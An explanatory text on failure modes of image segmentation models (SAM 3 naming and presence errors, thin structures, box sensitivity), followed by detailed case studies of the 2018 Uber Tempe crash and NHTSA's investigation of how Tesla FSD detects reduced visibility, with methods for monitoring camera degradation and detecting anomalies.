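Suppose two queries have found cats, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If the presence score is 0.95, the products are about 0.86 and 0.76, and a program that keeps everything above 0.5 returns both cats. If the presence score drops to 0.5, the products are 0.45 and 0.40, and the program returns neither cat, although their masks have not changed.

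In a comparison of shorter training runs, the presence score raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth from 0.77 to 0.82, but the mask score fell from 65.4 to 63.4, so the overall gain was small. Training on absent objects mattered more. The researchers added up to 30 "hard negatives" per picture, which are phrases for things that were not there but for which an earlier SAM 3 had produced masks. This raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 with little change in the outlines, as the mask score only rose from 62.4 to 62.8.

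The main training set has 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. SAM 3 proposed most of the masks, language models trained on human judgements checked them, and people focused on correcting the errors.

The benchmark that Carion and colleagues built multiplies two scores. One is the correlation for presence, from −1 to 1. The other is an F1 score for the masks on pictures that do contain the object, which falls if the model misses objects or returns false ones. SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, people scored 72.8, and the best earlier system scored 24.6. A separate breakdown, with a marginally different total for SAM 3, gives both parts:

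| | Presence | Masks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| SAM 3 with two checking models | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

SAM 3 would score about 62 if it matched people's presence score and kept its own mask score, and about 63 if it matched their mask score and kept its own presence score. The two parts therefore contribute about equally to the gap between SAM 3 and people on this benchmark. But the mask score doesn't measure only outlines, because a model that returns a good mask of the wrong apple for "red apple" loses points there too.

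People don't score 100, partly because the phrases are ambiguous. "Mouse" can be an animal or a device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Without a way to handle this ambiguity, SAM 3 tended to return masks for both readings at once. If half the training examples use one reading and half the other, giving each 50% confidence minimises the loss. The researchers added two alternative outputs and a classifier that chooses between them, which reduced overlapping masks by 15%.

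The SAM 3 paper also reports that the model has trouble with specialised terms outside its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones. The paper describes new concepts as inherently harder than new kinds of picture, and attributes the wide usefulness of SAM and SAM 2 to the fact that they only have to outline things. SAM 3 handles one or two attributes per phrase, so longer descriptions need a language model to break them into simple phrases. In video, it tracks each object without sharing information between tracks, which makes crowded scenes harder to resolve.

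### Correct outlines with the wrong names

An oracle test replaces one part of a system's output with the correct answer and measures how much the result improves. *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) applied such tests to SAM 3. The paper prompted SAM 3 with every category name in a benchmark and gave each pixel the name that scored highest for it. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 150 categories, this gave an mIoU of 37.5%.

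The first test used perfect outlines and took the names from SAM 3's own category scores. Large errors remained, and on ADE20K the result was worse than with SAM 3's own outlines. One possible reason is that, with a perfect outline, a wrong name mislabels every pixel of the object, whereas SAM 3's own output may have labelled some of those pixels correctly.

In the reverse test, they kept SAM 3's masks and gave each connected patch the correct category, meaning the one that covers most of the patch in the true labels. This raised the mIoU on ADE20K by 47.2 points, to about 85%. The best system in the paper that had trained on ADE20K's own masks scored 61.2%, though it had to predict the categories itself.

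In a third test, they set the presence score to 1 for every category in the picture. This improved the results on ADE20K, the street scenes of Cityscapes and the aerial photographs of iSAID. On all three datasets, correcting both the presence scores and the names gave better results than using perfect outlines.

The errors usually covered whole objects. Zhu and colleagues counted an object as failed if fewer than half of its pixels had the correct label. About 40% of objects failed in ADE20K, 41% in Cityscapes and 57% in iSAID. On average, between 93.6% and 98.5% of the pixels in failed objects had the wrong label. Poor outlines alone would more likely have left errors along the edges.

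The 47.2 points still overstate how good the outlines are, because the test penalises merging objects but not splitting them. Suppose a cushion covers 100 pixels of a picture and the sofa behind it covers 300. If SAM 3 returns them as one patch, the correction names the whole patch "sofa" and the cushion is lost. If the model splits the cushion into four patches, each is named "cushion" and the IoU is still perfect. A program that treated every pixel as its own patch would score 100% without finding any outlines.

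Measuring the masks directly gives more modest results. Among objects that SAM 3 labelled correctly over at least half their area, the median IoU was 77.9% on ADE20K, 71.7% on Cityscapes and 70.2% on iSAID. These outlines are useful but imperfect, and the figures exclude objects that SAM 3 failed to recognise.

### Cushion or pillow

In one photograph, SAM 3 traced a cushion with an IoU of 93.2% but labelled it "pillow". The benchmark has separate categories for cushions and pillows and allows only one label per object, so every pixel of the mask counted as wrong. Many people would accept either word for a cushion on a sofa, and SAM 3's training also lets it accept both for the same object.

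Zhu and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered. On 12 pictures with cushions, they replaced the prompt "cushion" with "pillow" but still counted the result as "cushion". The IoU for cushions rose from 7.5% to 49.1%. This overstates the gain, because the cushion and pillow categories now had the same prompt and tied. When ties went to pillow, the IoU for cushions was 24.2%. At least in these pictures, a good part of the error came from the benchmark's choice of word rather than a failure to detect the cushions.

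Wording doesn't explain all of SAM 3's errors. Similar substitutions for five other categories, including "train", "rider" and "baseball diamond", gained less than one point each. The new phrases were often close to the original, such as "table furniture" for "table", so better ones might have helped more. In another example, SAM 3 scored a clearly visible vehicle too low to pass the filter, so the vehicle was labelled background, which is a failure even if a synonym would have scored higher.

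The score also depends on the number and kind of categories. The unmodified SAM 3 had an mIoU of 83.5% on Pascal VOC, which has only 20 common categories plus background. The 37.5% on ADE20K therefore describes its performance with one list of 150 names, not its general ability to recognise objects.

Zhu and colleagues also built a remedy, which gives the preprint its title. They left SAM 3's weights unchanged and added 3.1 million trainable ones, less than 0.4% of the model's size, that adjust how the phrase influences the image features. For training they used only lists of the categories in each picture, without any masks. In one version the lists came from people and in the other from Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model (all figures are mIoU in percent):

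| | ADE20K | Cityscapes | iSAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 unchanged | 37.5 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| With lists from Qwen | 47.0 | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| With lists from people | 52.7 | 80.3 | 61.4 |

Lists from people may teach SAM 3 the annotators' habits, such as when to write "cushion". Lists from Qwen are less likely to do so, since Qwen had only the category names and the picture. Yet Qwen's lists produced most of the gain, which suggests that much of the problem is recognition. However, the added weights can also change the masks, so the table doesn't separate naming from outlining as cleanly as the oracle tests do. Other groups have had little time to repeat these experiments.

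### Branches, wires and camouflage

The oracle tests covered everyday scenes, streets and aerial views, where most objects are fairly compact. SAM's average IoU was only about 5% on retinal blood vessels and about 20% on roads in satellite images. In *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what makes such objects difficult. They tested SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM (a variant for thin structures), but not SAM 3, which did not exist yet.

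Their first measure of how tree-like an object is is called the contour pixel rate. It is the share of the object's pixels that lie within four horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel outside the object. In a solid square 100 pixels wide, the inner 92 by 92 pixels don't count, so the rate is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Every pixel counts in a blood vessel eight pixels wide, so its rate is 100%.

The second measure compares small and large windows. If a share *p* of a window belongs to the object, its impurity is

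$$G=1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p)$$

which is 0 for a window of one kind and 0.5 for an even mixture. The researchers calculated how much *G* varies between windows 127 pixels wide, and subtracted how much it varies between windows 3 pixels wide. In a dense tree, a tiny window may fall on a branch, on a gap or on an edge, so *G* varies a lot. Large windows all contain a similar mixture, so it varies little. The difference is therefore low for dense trees. (The paper in places associates high values with them, but its formula and results imply the opposite.)

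Zhang and colleagues filled the shapes of blood vessels and roads with plain textures, to remove other difficulties, and gave each model a tight box around the object. They then computed the rank correlation between tree-likeness and IoU, where −1 means that a more tree-like object always has a worse mask. The correlation averaged −0.92 when they measured tree-likeness by contour pixel rate. On real pictures it ranged from −0.94 for objects in cluttered videos to −0.22 for wires. The correlations for real pictures are stronger than they would be for single objects, because the researchers first averaged groups of 5 or 20 objects with similar scores.

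To measure contrast, the third property, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the texture inside an object from the texture just outside it, using the first layer of a ResNet-18. The more accurate this classifier was, the better the models' masks tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.32 for photographs of wild deer, many of them taken in poor light.

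SAM typically fills in the gaps between dense branches and returns one large region. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it treats the branches as the texture of a bigger, simpler shape. Equally thin but sparse structures cause less trouble, which supports this explanation and makes low resolution unlikely to be the only cause. However, the researchers didn't identify which part of the network is responsible.

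They call the limitation fundamental because it persisted after further training. Training on up to 1,024 detailed objects improved SAM's masks on average, but the masks were still worst for tree-like objects, even among the training examples. However, they trained only the mask decoder and left the much larger image encoder unchanged. Other networks they trained from scratch did not do sharply worse on such objects. The problem therefore seems to come from this family of models and its training, not from the objects themselves.

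### Who draws the box

Researchers usually test SAM with a tight box computed from the true mask, as in the medical audit of the spleen. Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, asked 2,500 people to draw boxes instead. Participants saw a picture for three seconds, then only the target object for three seconds, and then drew a box on the full picture with a mouse or a finger. This gave 25,000 boxes, 50 for each of 500 objects.

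SAM often produced different masks from similar boxes around the same object. For the largest version of SAM on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average IoU was 85%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points between people who had boxed the same object. Drawing from memory may have made the boxes less accurate than in ordinary use. But the quality of the mask was only weakly related to how closely the box matched the tight one, so careless drawing can't explain most of the variation.

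For a few objects, the researchers tried every box size around a fixed centre, about a million boxes per object. The IoU stayed high over wide ranges of sizes, but at some sizes within these ranges, a one-pixel change made the mask much worse. Some differences between people's masks may be reasonable, since a loose box around a cushion could also mean the cushion and the arm of the sofa. But the one-pixel failures show brittleness, because such a small change doesn't affect what the user means.

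To find bad cases faster, they started from the tight box and adjusted its edges step by step to make the mask worse, penalising boxes that people would be unlikely to draw. On average, IoU fell by about 30 points. On COCO, it fell from 87.5% to 74.7% for the largest SAM, and from 87.8% to 59.8% for the largest SAM 2.1, an update of SAM 2. An ordinary user will seldom meet these cases, because a program searched for the worst ones. The researchers didn't test SAM 3.

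### Old failures and new ones

Learned models largely avoid several failures of classical segmentation. A model that has learned what coins look like can return a separate mask for each of two touching coins, whereas a fixed brightness threshold merges them and the watershed transform may cut one coin into pieces. SAM 3 counted correctly in 93.8% of the pictures in CountBench, a counting test, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stray bright pixel between two objects doesn't automatically join them, because the mask doesn't depend on which foreground pixels touch.

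Crowded pictures are still difficult. SAM 3 has 200 queries, so it can return at most 200 objects at a time, less than half the average number in the tissue masks from Bolelli and colleagues' tests. To count that many, a program would have to cut the image into tiles and deal with the cells on the borders. The annotators of SAM 3's training pictures could draw one "group" mask around objects too small to separate.

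Weak contrast also remains a problem, as with Marr's two leaves, although the models now compare learned features and not just brightness. Narrow gaps are still a problem too, since SAM fills in the spaces between branches even when no noise bridges them. There is also still no general answer to what counts as one object. SAM and SAM 3 produce several interpretations and either select one or leave the choice to the user.

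Naming errors are new, because labelling connected components never produced names. A model can now also produce masks for things that aren't in the picture, which is why SAM 3 uses hard negatives, and it can miss every matching object when a single presence score is too low. Results can also now depend on the exact position of a box, though this resembles the old sensitivity to a threshold setting.

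These naming errors are harder to trace than a false bridge or a missing grain, which an engineer can see in the mask. A cushion labelled "pillow" has a clean outline, and nothing in the mask shows that the name is wrong. SAM 3 also needs a phrase or an example before it can search for anything. This is a serious limitation for driving, because an obstacle on the road may be something nobody thought to list.

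## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing category

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The system's software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown.

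The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact. Early news reports, such as Fortune (2018), relied on its preliminary findings that the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the system determined emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives these times as 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

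### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand of two lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from its left:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Sensor | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Lidar | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
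| 2.6 | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The car was slowing slightly for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay emergency braking for one second. When that second ended, the car was still travelling at 40.5 mph, and the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

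The car had eight radars, which measure distance with radio waves, one lidar on the roof, which measures it with laser pulses, and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to classify objects. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her, so a car with only cameras might have had less warning.

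The crash is weak evidence about convolutional networks. The NTSB doesn't describe the classifier's design, and it attributes every wrong category in its timeline to radar or lidar, not to the cameras.

### From a category to a predicted path

The software tracked each detected object from one measurement to the next, calculated its heading and speed, and assigned it a category. It usually also assigned a goal based on that category. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to move with the traffic in that lane. The software used the goal and the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own planned path, the car changed its plan or began to avoid the hazard.

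The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's category changed. The software assigned no goal to objects in the category "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but that better explains why the software gave her no goal than why it misclassified her. Neither report establishes why it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. The bicycle beside her may have contributed, and so may her surroundings, since labels can depend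 on context.

Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. It trained its operators to expect them, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered such pedestrians during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### How a walking person appears stationary

Suppose a pedestrian approaches a car's path from the side at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking speed, and will reach the middle of the path at the same moment as the car. Once a second, the software measures her distance *y* from the middle of the path. With *T* seconds left, it predicts how far from the middle she will be when the car arrives:

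$$\hat y = y - vT,\qquad v=\frac{y_{\text{previous}}-y}{1\ \text{second}}$$

If her category has just changed, the software has no previous position to use, so it sets *v* to zero:

| Seconds left | Measured distance (m) | Predicted distance with history (m) | Predicted distance after a change of category (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

If the car is two metres wide, anything within one metre of its centre line is in its path. With the pedestrian's tracking history, the software predicts the collision three seconds ahead. If her category changes before every measurement, each prediction treats her as stationary, even though she is closer every time. The software therefore still predicts a miss one second before impact, because she doesn't enter the car's path until 0.7 seconds before impact.

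The lost history was only part of the problem in Tempe, because a stable category would not have been enough if it was the wrong one. The timeline records no change of category from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software could build up a track of the "bicycle". At 1.4 metres a second, Herzberg would have moved 1.4 metres sideways in that time. Yet the last recorded prediction was that the bicycle would continue along the left lane, as its goal implied. The category also stayed "other" for a full second after the lidar first detected her, and the software treated her as stationary throughout.

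### Why the car didn't brake

Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. When it detected one, it waited for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would merely make the collision less severe.

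The recorded speeds put the car about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. To stop in that distance from 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, it needed a deceleration of

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 22.3}\approx 8.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This was more than the software's limit of 7 m/s² but less than the roughly 9 m/s² that the police calculated the car could average on that road. So the car could have stopped just in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes can't do.

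Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. The car's deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left. If it had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These rough estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

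The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. If the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

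### The operator, the company and the probable cause

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

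People are very poor at watching for failures in a system that seldom fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not guarded against this. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager with no experience in safety management.

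The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". The reason it gives is that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It lists these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against their automation complacency, all of which resulted from its inadequate safety culture
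- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transportation department

The investigators' statement of probable cause doesn't mention classification or braking. In a separate finding, they criticise Uber for not adequately managing the risk that its system would fail to classify a pedestrian in the middle of a block or predict her path.

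In *Death By Uber 4*, a commentary on the investigation, Green objects to this order of causes. He argues that the NTSB report explains why an operator inevitably becomes less vigilant after many uneventful trips, but then names the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB does not assign blame, but Green's objection still matters for prevention, because a replacement operator would have had the same monotonous task and the same software.

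### What changed afterwards

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if it changed the object's category. It could also assume that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it would only reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's safety systems switched on. It returned to two operators per car and installed a camera that detected when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

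Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. This was the company's own simulation, and the new version included other changes. The result also doesn't show whether keeping the history would have saved her if the category had kept changing, because the new version classified her correctly.

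The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which prescribes a method of classification or prediction. In two, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated cars on public roads and to evaluate those assessments. In two others, it asked Arizona to require an application for such tests, with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. In another, it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

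The last recommendation asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer has since acquired Uber's group, and the recommendation was closed in April 2024. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of its findings, describes the voluntary self-assessments as having very limited benefit.

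### Avoiding an obstacle without naming it

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the object ahead as unknown but detected that it was partly in the car's lane. It still planned a path around the object, passing on the right, which would have been safe if the object had stayed still. But Herzberg was walking to the right, and at 1.4 metres a second she would have covered 2.1 metres, about the width of the car, by the time it arrived. After 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

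A planner can avoid an object without knowing its category if it tracks the object's position and speed separately from the label. In the worked example, the prediction with history is correct whether the software calls the pedestrian a bicycle, a vehicle or nothing. Although a doubtful category should not override measured movement, the category can still improve the prediction. For example, a person waiting at the kerb and a post beside them are both stationary, but only the person may step into the road.

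When an object has only just appeared, the planner has no record of how it moves, and a cautious design can make the car brake unnecessarily. If the planner assumed that any unknown object might move towards the car's path at 2 metres a second, then with three seconds left it would have to treat every such object within six metres of the path as a threat, and the car might brake for objects such as rubbish bins. A short period of tracking would rule out many of these objects, and a detailed map of fixed objects, which Uber's cars already had, would rule out others.

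Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show how often the car would have braked for no reason at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe.

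## Tesla's cameras in glare and fog: detecting unfamiliar input

Uber's test car picked up Elaine Herzberg on radar and lidar seconds before it hit her, but the software misidentified her and wrongly predicted her path. In thick fog or low sun, a car that relies on cameras may not detect a person at all, because the picture may show too little of the road. The car then has to detect that its cameras are failing and warn the driver in time. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's cars do this when the Full Self-Driving system (FSD) is on. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it at all times.

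### From four crashes to 3.2 million vehicles

Manufacturers in the United States must report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four such reports, all about Teslas that crashed after entering sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

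On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with the system, whether or not they have failed, and includes two more model years.

By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. According to the summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

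In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed to a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that, if the cars had had the update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's summary opening the second stage (2026) extends the agency's concern to the updated system and adds six recent incidents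 for analysis.

There were probably more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

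Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Ott (2026) reports this in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, an article about a separate FSD investigation. Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

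A general instruction to stay alert doesn't tell a driver when the cameras have stopped working. A driver can see that there is fog, but not how much of the road the software can still detect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to step in. The agency also lists public statements that could give drivers the opposite impression. For example, when someone posted a video of FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether such statements are accurate.

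One of the letter's 24 requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title is poor evidence of what Tesla concluded. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on this document, photon counting and the individual crashes.

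By early December 2026, no recall or closure of the case had become public. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. In the announcement, which Teslarati reproduces in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and more natural speeds in bad weather, but gives no figures for glare or fog.

### What the public records leave open

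Several failures could have caused the crashes. The cameras may have lost the information, or the network that detects vehicles may have missed something still visible in the picture. The degradation detector may have classified a bad picture as good, or classified it correctly but triggered the alert too late. NHTSA's findings suggest that more than one of these failures occurred in some crashes, because FSD missed both the vehicle ahead and the poor visibility.

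The public records do not show which network component failed. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA was still asking Tesla to describe the algorithms that detect degraded visibility. The agency asked about two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the threshold, and how often each version was right or wrong. With that information, an engineer could begin to tell whether the problem was too few training examples or a badly chosen threshold.

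Much of Tesla's evidence may stay confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for marked material on eight incidents. In a case brought by the *Washington Post*, a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and the hardware and software versions of Tesla's cars qualify as confidential, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The redactions affect other cases too. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes from federal filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and asked how much the public can learn from them.

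The case is therefore evidence that a camera-based system failed to detect when common conditions exceeded its limits. The public documents don't describe the design of the networks, so the case isn't evidence about convolutional networks in particular.

### Checking whether a picture is usable

The simplest monitor measures the picture itself. It can count the pixels at maximum brightness, which indicate glare, or measure the difference between neighbouring pixels, which falls when the picture is blurred or foggy.

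Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background exponentially with distance:

$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-3d/V}$$

Here *C*₀ is the contrast close up, *d* is the distance and *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Suppose a car ahead is 60 brightness levels darker than its surroundings and the visibility is 100 metres. At 50 metres the difference is about 13 levels, and at 100 metres it is 3, which camera noise can easily hide. A program can also use the formula to estimate visibility from the contrast of objects at known distances, such as lane markings.

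Glare can be harder to detect because it may cover very little of the picture. In a 1,280 by 960 pixel picture covering 50 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away is about 26 pixels wide. A saturated patch 40 pixels across would hide it completely but take up only 0.1% of the picture. An average over the whole frame would hardly change, so a monitor has to give more weight to the part of the road the Tesla is about to use. A monitor could also mistake the back of a white lorry for fog, because the lorry can fill the picture with equally uniform pixels.

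Software can undo the damage only if the sensor recorded the information. If the sensor has saturated, a car and the sky behind it have the same value, and no later processing can separate them. If the information was lost when the camera converted its readings into an ordinary picture, a network that uses the readings directly can avoid the loss. Tesla's claim about photon counting may be based on something like this, but NHTSA had to ask for a technical description and the test results.

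A warning also has to come early. At 60 mph, or 26.8 metres a second, a driver who needs two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 105 metres before stopping. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an alert triggered only when a stopped car becomes visible comes too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

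A second kind of monitor uses the network's own output. The softmax confidence that a classifier reports is a poor guide, as the fooling images showed. A common alternative is to train several networks from different starting points and measure how much they disagree:

$$D=H\!\left(\frac1M\sum_m p_m\right)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Here *p*ₘ is the prediction of network *m*, *M* is the number of networks and *H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the categories. Suppose one network gives a patch of road a 90% probability of being a vehicle and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so *D* is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 50%, the average is the same but *D* is 0. The first case suggests that training did not determine how to classify such a patch, and the second that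 the patch itself is ambiguous.

This method can fail because networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake. If all of them classify a grey blur as empty road with 99% confidence, *D* is zero and the monitor gives no warning.

A different type of sensor is less likely to share that mistake. If radar shows an object 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without first working out which. Two forward cameras give much weaker protection in fog or low sun, because the same conditions affect both.

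Tesla also uses a cabin camera to check whether drivers are paying attention, and the same conditions can impair it. Digital Trends reports in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the eyes. People put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so low sun can weaken both the road cameras and the cabin camera at the same time. Tesla claims in its notes for version 15 that attention monitoring now works more often with hats and sunglasses.

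### Objects that nobody labelled

An image of a mattress on a motorway in bright sunshine would pass any check of picture quality. A system needs anomaly segmentation to find the mattress. This method gives each pixel a score for how unlikely it is to belong to any known category.

Hermann Blum and colleagues introduced the Fishyscapes benchmark for this task in 2019. One part contains street scenes with objects from other photographs pasted in. Another uses real photographs of small obstacles on the road, from an earlier collection called Lost and Found. The benchmark has two main measures. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous as the threshold varies. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

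Using low softmax confidence as the anomaly score gave an average precision of only about 2% on the Lost and Found part, with an FPR95 of 45%. DenseHybrid, a 2022 method, reached an average precision of about 44% and an FPR95 of about 6%, and later methods have scored higher.

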